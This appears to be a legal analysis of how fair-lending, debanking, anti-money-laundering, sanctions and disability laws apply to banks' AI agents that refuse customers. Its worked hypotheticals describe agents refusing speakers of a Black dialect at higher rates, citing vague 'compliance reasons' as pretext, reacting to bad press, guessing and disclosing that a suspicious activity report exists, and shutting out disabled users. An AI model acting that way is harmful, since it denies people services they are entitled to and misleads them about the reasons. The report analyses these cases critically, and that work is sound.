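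The exceptions in the two statutes also differ. The Fair Housing Act exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than protected characteristics such as race. That exemption would be pointless if neutral factors could never lead to liability. ECOA's exceptions let lenders, for example, ask about age or marital status for certain purposes, which could otherwise count as disparate treatment. In the CFPB's view, these exceptions do not suggest that Congress was considering disparate impact.

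Opponents rely on the legislative history of the 1976 version of ECOA, which added race, religion, national origin and age to the original ban on discrimination by sex and marital status. The Senate report said that courts and agencies could judge a lender by the effects of its practices, not only its motives. It cited as a guide *Griggs*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in employment law. Opponents also point out that courts must consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages under ECOA, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that intentional conduct comes in degrees, and that legislative history is not enough when the statute has no language about effects.

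The CFPB's position is hardest to reconcile with another section of the Fair Housing Act. That section forbids businesses that deal in home loans to "discriminate against any person" because of race, wording that closely resembles ECOA's, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact too. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this holding, and that the appraiser exemption is in the same section. That is a fair distinction, but a judge could as easily conclude that "discriminate" means the same thing in both laws. The CFPB's opponents have little case law on ECOA itself. Two federal appeals courts accepted disparate impact under ECOA in the 1980s without analysing its text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact without deciding the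 question.

Many commenters, including state attorneys general, objected that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decisions. The CFPB responded that lenders remain liable for neutral policies that serve as proxies or pretexts, and that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would extend credit to more people. The point about proxies doesn't help much with a language model, because if the model learned a harmful pattern in training without the lender's knowledge, nobody chose a proxy.

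### Would-be applicants and the Townstone case

ECOA protects applicants, whom it defines as people who apply to a creditor. In 2020 the CFPB sued Townstone Financial, a mortgage lender, over statements on its radio show that allegedly discouraged Black listeners from applying (Public Citizen, *Seventh Circuit Holds ECOA Prohibits Discrimination Against Prospective Applicants*). The district court dismissed the case, reasoning that a prospective applicant doesn't fit the Act's definition of an applicant, according to McGuireWoods.

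In *CFPB v. Townstone Financial, Inc* (Ripple, 2024), a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision. The Act authorises regulations that prevent "circumvention or evasion", and a lender that drives people away before they apply would evade the Act's ban on discrimination. The panel decided only that such a claim can exist, not whether Townstone's statements were unlawful. The decision came two weeks after *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Mondaq's *Applying Loper Bright the Seventh Circuit Holds That ECOA Protects Prospective Applicants* counts it among the first appellate rulings to apply that case.

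The CFPB relied on the same authority in 2026 to narrow the ban on discouragement. The ban now covers only spoken or written words and visual images, so a decision about where to open a branch no longer counts. A statement is discouragement only if the lender directs it at the applicants or would-be applicants concerned and knows, or has reason to know, that it would make a reasonable person believe the lender would refuse her, or offer her worse terms, because of a protected characteristic. The commentary now lists some permitted statements, including support for local police and advice to check a neighbourhood's crime statistics. Several commenters noticed that the list closely follows the remarks in the Townstone case.

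A chat agent's replies are written statements directed at one person, so they clearly fall within the new definition. The commentary still prohibits "interview scripts" that discourage applications on a prohibited basis, and a lender's written instructions to its agent are close to such a script. The lender's knowledge is harder to prove, because it may not have foreseen what the model would write. The CFPB says a lender "cannot feign ignorance" of a statement's effect and leaves disputes to the fact-finder. As with an invented lending policy, a lender will find it harder to plead ignorance when its own logs contain hundreds of discouraging replies.

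The new rule will mostly not cover soft refusals. It permits statements "encouraging consumers to seek out resources to develop their financial literacy", which nearly describes an agent's reply when it answers a loan question with an article on building good credit. If the agent sent that article mostly to Black customers and application forms mostly to white ones, no single message would make a reasonable reader think the lender had rejected her because of her race. The rule also no longer treats encouraging one group as discouraging others, so an agent that invites only some visitors to apply does not thereby discourage the ones it ignores. Customers turned away in these ways would also struggle to claim disparate treatment under ECOA, because they never became applicants.

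The CFPB accepts that its changes may lead some consumers not to apply for credit and may make credit harder for some to get. One commenter saw a further incentive for mortgage lenders to discourage people before they apply, because lenders have to report the applications they deny. If an AI agent steers a customer away before she applies, the lender's reported denials don't include her.

### The lawsuits against the rule

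Two non-profit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on May 27. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), they challenge the rule's substance and the process that produced it. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) describes the companies as fair lending consultancies, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

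The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which might have kept the old rule in place during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts. They object to the same parts of the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs.

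If either court strikes down the rule, lenders will not necessarily be liable for what their agents did in the meantime. ECOA protects lenders that follow a CFPB regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. A lender would still have to show that it was following the rule, which may be difficult if it never looked at whom its agent refused.

### Laws that still reach unequal refusals

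The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans, and no agency can undo the Supreme Court's ruling on that point. A rule from the federal housing department (HUD, 2023) sets out how to prove such a claim. The claimant must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest. If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to serve that interest. The Supreme Court also warned that a statistical gap alone is not enough, and that the claimant must connect it to a particular policy.

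HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact rule, and it does not seem to have issued a final version. In the proposal, HUD objects that its rules presume discrimination whenever "any variance in outcomes" exists between groups, according to Compliance Alliance's *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026). If the rule were deleted, courts would decide these claims without guidance from HUD's regulations, as Lehman explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026). Kelly's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects whether or not the rule is deleted.

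The Fair Housing Act doesn't protect every customer whom ECOA protects. It covers loans to buy, build, improve or repair a home, or loans secured by one, but not ordinary personal loans. It also doesn't ban discrimination based on age or on income from public assistance. If a mortgage agent unintentionally turns away retired people more often than others, neither the Fair Housing Act nor the current Regulation B covers the disparity.

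State law fills some of these gaps. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending models. According to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), the state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early in a three-stage automated process, and that its models disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. An agent that turns people away in a chat, before anyone reviews their full details, works much like a knockout rule.

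The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to assess its models for discriminatory effects, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*. She relied on the state's Consumer Protection Act as well as on ECOA, so the 2026 rule removes only part of the legal basis for a similar case. Earnest must now report regularly to her office. It must also maintain a detailed governance structure, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The case ended in a settlement rather than a court order, so it shows what one state will pursue but sets no precedent.

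Other states have signalled that they will keep enforcing their laws. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). But states, which can enforce the federal Regulation B themselves, can no longer use it as fully as before. Their attorneys general complained to the CFPB that narrowing the regulation's ban on discouragement would limit their power to enforce it.

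Section 1981, a federal civil rights law from 1866, gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make contracts. It applies to all kinds of contracts, including personal loans and bank accounts. But the Supreme Court has limited it to intentional discrimination, and since 2020 has required claimants to prove that they would have had the contract if not for their race.

### An agent that refuses speakers of one dialect

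Suppose 10,000 customers ask a lender's agent about loans, and 2,000 of them write in a dialect used mostly by Black Americans. The agent refuses 240 of those 2,000 customers (12%) and 640 of the other 8,000 (8%). Nobody at the lender intended this or knew about it. A gap this large among this many customers would almost never occur by chance, but the two groups may differ in income or debt, which could explain the gap.

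The lender can find out by writing the same questions in both dialects, with identical finances, and comparing the agent's replies. If the gap remains, the agent is reacting to the language. This test doesn't measure the difference in refusal rates between races. Suppose that 80% of the customers who write in the dialect are Black, as are 10% of the rest, and that the agent reacts only to dialect. It would then refuse 256 of 2,400 Black customers (10.7%) and 624 of 7,600 others (8.2%). The gap between races is about two and a half percentage points, compared with four between dialects, because some Black customers write in standard English and some people who use the dialect are not Black.

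| Legal theory | Where it applies | Evidence a refused customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment under ECOA | Credit applications | Proof that the lender used dialect as a proxy for race, or that the agent acted on race itself |
| Discouragement under Regulation B | Credit applications and inquiries | A message that would lead a reasonable person to think race was the reason |
| Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Refusal rates by race, a link to the agent's handling of dialect, and a better alternative if the lender justifies the practice |
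| State consumer protection or civil rights law | Depends on the state | Unequal effects in some states, intent in others |
| Section 1981 | Contracts of any kind | Intentional discrimination, and proof that race made the difference |

If the customers wanted mortgages, they would have a strong disparate impact claim once they had shown what caused the gap. A lender can usually justify requiring a minimum income, but it would struggle to justify an agent that reacts to dialect. An agent that treated both dialects alike would serve the lender's purposes at least as well.

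A customer who wanted an unsecured $8,000 loan would have no such federal claim under the current Regulation B. In Massachusetts, the attorney general might treat the lender's failure to check its agent as an unfair practice, as she did with Earnest. In a state whose law requires intent, the customer might have no claim, even with the same transcript.

Disparate treatment becomes more plausible if the lender discovers the gap and leaves the agent running, although knowledge is not the same as intent. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court distinguishes between choosing a policy because it harms a group and choosing it despite that harm. But an internal message welcoming the result would be powerful evidence of intent, and months of inaction would make the lender's account harder to believe.

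The customer could also argue that the agent infers her race from her dialect and refuses her for that reason. The criterion would then be race, which isn't neutral. She could support this by testing whether the agent refuses the same requests from customers who write in standard English but mention that they are Black. It is unsettled whether a court would accept a claim of disparate treatment by a model when no person intended it.

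### Testing when federal rules do not require it

Several industry commenters who supported the rule told the CFPB that they would have to keep examining the effects of their policies because the Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply. Testing can also uncover disparate treatment, which all of these laws prohibit, and find creditworthy customers whom the agent is turning away. Matched questions like those in the dialect example are inexpensive to run and require no information about any real customer's race.

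ECOA gives lenders some protection from having their own test results used against them. Under amendments from 1996, neither agencies nor applicants can use the results of a qualifying self-test in a discrimination case under the Act, as long as the lender corrects the likely violations it finds. A test that uses matched questions can qualify because it creates new data, but an analysis of existing loan files can't.

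The 2026 rule deleted a reference to prospective applicants from the regulation's version of this protection. The CFPB called the edit technical and said it intended no change in substance. State attorneys general feared that people who had never applied could now use the test results, and that lenders would be less willing to test as a result. The uncertainty is awkward for lenders with chat agents, because many people in those chats have not applied.

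The CFPB also objects more broadly to the legal pressure behind such testing. It argues that lenders who fear disparate impact claims have to study outcomes by race and sex, and will then adjust their policies to even them out. In its view, this can lead them to treat similar people differently because of race, which discrimination law is meant to stop. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that disparate impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". Some supporters of the rule added that lenders avoid useful new products because they can't predict the effects on each group. Opponents answered that the agency had given no examples of lenders balancing outcomes in this way. They also argued that the supply of credit, unlike that of university places, isn't fixed, so lending to one applicant doesn't mean refusing another.

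The objection is stronger against some repairs than others. Retraining the agent to give the same answer in both dialects removes a difference in treatment and takes no customer's race into account. Approving Black customers on easier terms until the refusal rates match would be disparate treatment. Choosing between two equally accurate agents because one has a smaller racial gap in refusals falls between these. The chosen agent would apply the same rules to every customer, but the lender would have picked it with racial outcomes in mind, which is what Scalia objected to.

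Lenders often estimate applicants' race from names and addresses to check their own compliance, and they asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep doing so. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to explain other agencies' laws.

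## Bank accounts: penalties for refusing and penalties for serving

ECOA doesn't help a customer who is refused an ordinary bank account, because the account isn't credit. For a long time, banks had much more to fear from serving the wrong people than from refusing lawful customers. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after criminals had moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. Two years later a federal regulator listed TD among nine large banks whose policies may have kept lawful customers from getting services because of their beliefs or their line of business. An agent that handles account applications can get a bank into trouble by accepting a criminal or by refusing a lawful customer.

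### When a bank has to refuse

Before opening an account, a US bank must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, usually a Social Security number. It must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time. These duties come from the customer identification rule under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The bank also needs written procedures for customers whose identity it can't verify, including rules for when it will refuse or close an account.

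The identification rule allows more ways to verify a customer than many automated identity checks do. A bank may verify a customer without documents, for example by comparing her details with a reporting agency's records, and its procedures have to cover people who can't show an unexpired photo ID. A customer whose passport has expired should therefore have another way to prove who she is. The bank can't cite the rule as its reason for refusing her if its agent turns her away as soon as the document check fails.

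Banks must also monitor the accounts they open. If a bank has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, generally within 30 days. Filing a report doesn't require the bank to close the account, but banks often close accounts after repeated reports because each report takes staff time and an examiner may later ask why they kept the customer.

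Sanctions rules are much less flexible. Americans must freeze the property of people and companies that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists, and of companies that listed people own by half or more. If a listed person's money has reached the bank, the bank must hold it and report it to OFAC within 10 business days. An agent that declines a listed customer but sends her deposit back has therefore committed wrongful service.

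Civil liability for sanctions breaches is strict, so a bank can owe a penalty even if it didn't know whom it was dealing with. In January 2025 the Treasury set the usual maximum at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A $2,000 transfer could bring a penalty of up to $377,700, and a $1 million transfer up to $2 million. Under OFAC's guidelines, the starting penalty for ordinary mistakes is far lower. For a non-egregious $2,000 transfer, it is half the value, or $1,000, if the bank itself reports the transfer, and $10,000 if OFAC finds out some other way. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

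The maximum penalties tempt banks to refuse anyone whose name resembles one on the list, but refusing can also be expensive. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the credit bureau TransUnion, comparing only first and last names, had flagged him as a possible match. A jury awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages for them. Ramirez sued the credit bureau and not the dealer, but a bank's agent can make the same mistake. Asking for a date of birth would clear up many such matches and is worth the customer's time.

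TD's failures were far larger. According to the Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, and three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through it. FinCEN's share of the penalty was $1.3 billion. The Bank Secrecy Act allows a civil penalty of up to $71,545, under the figures FinCEN set in 2025, for each day a bank wilfully fails to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme. One badly judged account would not produce a case like TD's, but an agent might if it accepted any explanation for the source of a deposit in every conversation for years.

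### The campaign against debanking

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14331 against debanking, the practice of refusing or closing accounts for reasons unrelated to a customer's individual financial risk. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, bank regulators must remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals. They must also review banks for policies that encouraged debanking, take remedial action that can include fines, and refer cases based on religion to the Attorney General. Under the order, banks should base these decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses".

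The order binds federal agencies, but it could not give customers a right to an account. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026) points out that no such right exists in the Constitution or any federal statute. Regulators can still penalize banks for refusing customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in September 2025 that it would consider a bank's record on debanking when ruling on licensing applications and rating the bank's service to its local community. The OCC (2025) also promised to check whether its own anti-money-laundering supervision was contributing to debanking.

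Suppose a gun shop owner applies for a business account at a bank that has told its agent to send every firearms business to a senior reviewer. The gun shop waits two weeks for its account, while a bakery gets one the same day. The agent's decision is not individualized, because it considered only the applicant's industry. If the agent had flagged the shop for reporting $200,000 a month in cash sales with two employees, it would have relied on facts about that business that are relevant to financial crime. It would also have to flag a bakery with the same figures.

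### What the OCC found

The OCC asked the nine largest banks it supervises for their policies and published preliminary findings in December 2025. Between 2020 and 2023, the banks had restricted services to industries such as coal, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco, adult entertainment and digital assets, often because of how serving them might look to the public. The OCC (2025) counted a policy as a restriction even if it only required "escalated reviews and approvals", so it may also count a policy under which a bank's AI agent refers every gun shop to a human.

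Some banks also required extra review for customers with bad press. One policy covered clients with "negative media and/or controversy", and others mentioned demonstrations and strikes. An agent that can search the web could easily revive this practice without any policy, by looking up an applicant and reacting to the tone of the coverage. Banks have good reason to look for news of fraud or money laundering, but a report that someone led a strike is not evidence of either.

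Adam Levitin, a professor of law and finance at Georgetown University, called the preliminary report a "nothing burger" and the banks' conduct "100% legal", according to Banking Dive, because the OCC had found heightened review but no denials of service. He also disputed that "unlawful debanking" exists as a category separate from refusals that already break laws such as those against racial discrimination.

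The final report, published on October 14, 2026, did include denials. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes several. PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One declined a gun rights group and organisations that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to its politics from internal records. These cases answer Levitin's factual objection, but his legal objection still stands. Although the PNC case involved credit, ECOA does not prohibit lenders from denying credit over political opinion.

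The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages from the banks, but could not determine how common such refusals were. Not every case in the report established a political refusal. TD employees raised concerns about an anti-immigration nonprofit that wanted a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew its application because it didn't qualify for the programme.

Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said that the banks had built bureaucracies that cut customers off or "created procedural frictions that achieved the same result as a practical matter", which is close to a definition of soft refusal. He also said that the agency was not forcing banks to serve every customer and would consider further rule changes, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026).

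### Who must follow the new rules

In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, issued a joint rule on reputation risk. The rule defines this as the risk that something a bank does could harm its public image for reasons "not clearly and directly related" to its financial or operational condition. The agencies may no longer criticise or penalise a bank on that ground, or push banks to drop customers over political or religious views, protected speech, or lawful but politically disfavoured business. Spencer Fane adds that examiners can't avoid the ban by relabelling the concern as a compliance or operational risk.

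The rule imposes no duties on banks. It neither requires them to serve anyone nor stops them from considering their own reputation in private business decisions (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) adopted a similar rule in June. The Federal Reserve proposed one in February but was not on regulators' September list of agencies with final rules. The Supreme Court had already held in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce banks and insurers into cutting off a group to suppress its speech.

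Florida, Tennessee and Idaho have enacted fair-access laws that bind banks, and Spencer Fane lists nine other states that have proposed or are exploring similar laws.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14331 | Federal agencies | Removing reputation risk from guidance and reviewing banks for debanking |
| OCC and FDIC rule; NCUA rule | The agencies themselves | No pressure on institutions to drop customers over their views or lawful business |
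| Florida law | Financial institutions, for all services | No refusals based on politics, religion, business sector or a "social credit score"; a yearly attestation under penalty of perjury |
| Tennessee law | Institutions with more than $100 billion in assets, and insurers; not for loans | Similar bans; written reasons within 30 days if the customer asks within 90 days |
| Idaho law | Banks and payment processors with more than $100 billion in assets | No social-credit scoring tied to, for example, religion, speech or lawful firearms business; written explanation within 14 days of a request |

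A national bank's agent would have to recognise a request for reasons made in a chat. A customer in Boise who types "I want to know why you closed my account" may have started a 14-day period, and replying with a link to the help pages doesn't stop it.

Customers who sue mostly have to rely on state law. In its cases against Capital One and JPMorgan Chase, the Trump family makes only state-law claims, such as breach of the account agreement and violations of consumer protection statutes. When Spencer Fane reviewed the cases in June 2026, no court had ruled on the merits of either. JPMorgan denies that it closed Trump's accounts for political reasons.

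Federal enforcers are looking for statutes they can apply directly to the banks. In September 2025, the CFPB asked its enforcement lawyers to report any past investigation that had found evidence of debanking, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Opens ‘Debanking’ Probe Even as Employees Remain Sidelined*. In March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that helping banks to debank people might be an unlawful business practice. The Justice Department reportedly subpoenaed several of the banks that June. After the OCC's final report, the CFPB moved against the nine banks. Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) calls this one of the bureau's few actions under the current administration.

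The CFPB may not have the powers it needs. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that the pledge could conflict with the limits of the agency's authority and its promise to avoid "novel legal theories". The CFPB's *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans and Fighting Debanking* relies on ECOA and FCRA, especially their notice requirements. But ECOA covers only credit and doesn't protect political views, and FCRA requires a notice but doesn't forbid the refusal. The CFPB could try its general power over unfair practices, but in a 2023 case brought by banking and business groups, a federal judge in Texas ruled that this power does not cover discrimination.

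### How much the financial-crime rules explain

The banks say that the government led them to refuse customers. JPMorgan told Axios that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious, and that its own policies prohibit political and religious discrimination. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, supports the shift in supervision towards "material financial risk". The banks benefit from this explanation because it moves much of the blame to their supervisors, but it also has independent support. In 2023, under the previous administration, the Treasury found that many decisions to drop whole categories of customers for fear of money laundering were "indiscriminate" and "overly broad".

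A bank can face a penalty like TD's for keeping a bad customer, but until recently it risked little more than a complaint if it closed a legitimate customer's account. These incentives can lead a compliance department to close too many accounts even if it has no political motive. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changing its programme requirements to put less weight on paperwork and more on stopping illicit finance. Until it finishes the reform, the duties that encouraged banks to be so cautious remain in place.

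The explanation doesn't fit every case, since money laundering rules give nobody a reason to alter records to hide a customer's politics. The OCC accepts that financial-crime duties can justify a refusal but warns that banks could use them as a "pretext". A bank's AI agent might give that pretext unprompted, because "compliance reasons" is a common phrase in letters about closed accounts. The bank should be able to name the transaction or the failed check behind the phrase.

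Other customers have lost accounts for reasons the campaign largely ignores. Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported in June that banks had abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers in recent months. Experts believe the banks were responding to the Trump administration's restrictive immigration policies, but they are inferring the motive, and some of the closures may have had ordinary causes.

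If the experts are right, government pressure led banks to close accounts in the same year that the government campaigned against closures. Those customers would get little help from that campaign. The executive order covers political beliefs, religious beliefs and lawful business activities, and the CFPB's definition of debanking covers only the first two. Neither mentions nationality or immigration status. Some federal courts apply Section 1981 to discrimination against non-citizens, but a customer would still have to prove that the discrimination was intentional.

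An agent fine-tuned on records from a period when the bank's staff closed many immigrants' accounts may learn the same caution and treat a foreign passport as a warning sign. But the identification rule, as the Treasury and the bank regulators wrote it in 2003, allows a bank to accept a foreign passport number from a customer who has no US taxpayer number.

### What an agent may tell a refused customer

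Banks have often closed accounts without explanation, on the theory that giving any reason might expose a suspicious activity report (SAR). On September 2, 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC rejected that theory in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC had asked for comments on payments fraud in 2025, and commenters wanted to know how banks could give customers timely explanations without breaking the secrecy rule. The statement explains a distinction that FinCEN's regulation already made and does not change the law.

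A bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or any information that would reveal that one exists, because a suspect who learned of a report could obstruct an investigation or endanger the people who filed it. But the ban does not cover "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents" on which the report is based. The bank may discuss dates, amounts and parties, even with the subject of the report, and even if someone familiar with the reporting rules could infer from them that the bank had probably filed one.

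The agencies list seven kinds of message that would not typically reveal a report:

- asking for information that the bank needs to understand the customer relationship
- telling a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity
- telling her that the bank rejected a deposit for such a reason
- asking about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money
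- warning her about fraud schemes, including ones she may have joined unknowingly
- explaining the bank's policies or decisions on an account
- asking who sent or will receive a transfer

The list is not complete, and banks must still judge each case. The statement also applies to community banks, according to the OCC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2026), so a small bank that rents a vendor's chat agent should check the vendor's standard wording. The vendor may have duties of its own, since FinCEN's definition of a bank includes each of the bank's agents in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) cautions that the statement creates no safe harbour. The law firm advises banks to rewrite customer scripts that default to silence and to train staff never to confirm or deny a report.

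Take a man who repairs phones for a living. On March 3 and 5 his account received three transfers totalling $14,200 from people he had never dealt with before, and on March 5 he sent $13,900 on to someone else. The pattern resembles that of a money mule, a person who passes on stolen money, sometimes without knowing it. The bank decides to close his account on April 30, and he asks the agent why. An agent that reveals too little might write:

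> We have decided to end our relationship with you. This decision is final, and for security reasons we cannot provide any further information.

No federal secrecy rule requires this reply. If the transfers were payments for a bulk sale of used phones, he doesn't know that an invoice might settle the matter. He also can't tell whether the bank objects to the transfers, his immigration status or something he posted online. The reply may be lawful in a state without a fair-access law, but in Idaho or Tennessee a large bank could not answer a formal request for reasons this way. If the bank relied on a consumer report, it must also give him the FCRA notice.

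A lawful and useful reply would give him the facts and something to do about them:

> We plan to close your account on April 30 because of activity that may involve fraud. On March 3 and 5 you received three transfers totalling $14,200, and on March 5 you sent $13,900 to another account. If you have invoices or messages that explain these payments, please upload them here by April 15. A member of our fraud team will read them and can change the decision. Criminals sometimes ask people to pass on money for them, so please tell us if someone asked you to do this. You can move your remaining balance to another bank until April 30.

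The agencies' examples cover each part of this reply, which connects the closure with suspected fraud, describes the transactions, asks about their purpose and warns about a known scheme. A well-informed reader might guess that a SAR exists, but the bank hasn't revealed one. The agent must confirm that it is talking to the account holder, and it must not promise the review unless an employee with authority will carry it out. It should also leave out details that could help a thief, such as the exact amount that triggers an alert. The bank may have good reason to say less in some cases, such as when law enforcement asks it to keep an account open.

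The third reply is unlawful if the bank has filed a report:

> Our compliance team has reported these transfers to the authorities, so we are required to close your account.

The first half reveals the SAR, and the second half is false because filing a report doesn't require the bank to close anything. A bank that discloses a report can owe a civil penalty of up to $100,000, and a wilful disclosure can lead to a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. The message may have been an attempt at openness, and it may even have been a guess. Plenty of public text explains that banks file reports after transfers like these, so a model can write "we have probably filed a report" without access to any record. If a report exists, the customer has still heard about it from his bank, even if the model was guessing.

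A less obvious mistake is to tell customers truthfully that no report has been filed about them. If the agent tells most people "no, we haven't filed anything about you" and tells the rest that it can't discuss the subject, the rest can infer that a report exists. FinCEN explained in 2010 that this is why banks also shouldn't disclose that they haven't filed a report. The agent should give everyone who asks the same answer, for instance that the bank never comments on whether such reports exist. It also shouldn't have access to SAR records. It can write a lawful reply using only the transactions and the decision, and it can't leak a report it has never seen, although it can still guess that one exists.

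No comparable secrecy rule applies to sanctions. A bank may tell a customer that it has frozen her payment under OFAC's rules, and she can apply to OFAC for its release. An agent that treats a frozen payment like a SAR and refuses to discuss it would keep her from learning that she can apply.

### Europe and Britain

Under the European Union's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014, anyone legally resident in the EU has the right to a basic payment account, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. Americans have no such right. Member states must make sure that enough banks offer these accounts. A bank has 10 business days after receiving a complete application to open the account or refuse it. It must refuse if opening the account would break the anti-money-laundering rules, and member states may let it refuse someone who already has an account in the country.

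A bank that refuses a basic account must immediately tell the customer in writing the specific reason and how to complain. It may withhold the reason only if disclosing it would conflict with national security, public policy or the money laundering rules. The directive also forbids banks to discriminate against EU residents because of nationality, religion or political opinion, among other grounds. It binds banks through national law, whereas the American executive order binds only agencies. In Germany or France, the phone repairer could point to a right to an account and make the bank justify its refusal, though suspected money laundering might still be a valid reason.

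The United Kingdom also requires its largest banks to offer basic accounts, and it tightened the rules on closures after the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's accounts in 2023. For contracts made since April 28, 2026, a bank that ends an open-ended payment account must give 90 days' notice instead of two months. It must also explain the decision clearly enough for the customer to understand and say how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Exceptions include cases of suspected serious crime.

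Britain's secrecy rules are stricter. A bank employee who reveals a report of suspected money laundering, or an investigation into it, commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. A bank that is suspicious of a payment may also have to wait for the National Crime Agency's consent before making it. The agency has seven working days to respond, and if it refuses, the payment can stay blocked for another 31 days. During that time the agent may be able to tell the customer little more than that the payment is delayed. British law has no exception as explicit as FinCEN's for disclosing underlying facts, so a bank would need legal advice before letting its agent send a customer in London the reply that was lawful for the phone repairer in America.

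## Disabled customers: refusal through the design of the service

Disabled customers often lose a service without anyone deciding anything about them, whereas when a bank closes the phone repairer's account, someone has at least looked at his transfers. A voice agent mishears a man whose speech is slurred after a stroke, asks him three times to repeat himself and ends the call. A woman who types five words a minute with a switch needs eight minutes for a forty-word answer, but the chat closes after five minutes. A face check tells a blind applicant to centre her face in an oval she can't see. If she explains the problem to an agent whose instructions list only one way to verify customers, the agent may send her the same link again.

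ECOA is little help here because it doesn't prohibit discrimination based on disability. In the United States, disabled customers rely mainly on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, under which they usually don't have to prove that the company meant to exclude them.

### What the ADA requires of a business

Title III of the ADA applies to private businesses that serve the public, and it names banks, insurance offices and shops as examples. These businesses must give disabled people full and equal enjoyment of their services. They may not set conditions that tend to screen out disabled people unless the conditions are necessary to provide the service, and they may not charge extra for an accommodation. A bank that opens accounts only by selfie in effect requires good eyesight and a steady hand, which tends to screen out disabled people.

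A business must also communicate effectively with customers who have impaired hearing, vision or speech. Under Justice Department guidance reproduced on the website Corada, communication has to be "as effective as communication with others". A text chat might meet this standard for the man with slurred speech if it can do everything the voice agent can, but a chat that only answers general questions would not.

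The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires automated systems that answer a business's calls to offer effective real-time communication to people who use text telephones or relay services. Some relay operators read a deaf caller's typed words aloud and type out the reply, while others repeat the words of callers whose speech is hard to understand. The National ADA Center's *Effective Communication* explains that businesses must answer relay calls in the same way as other calls.

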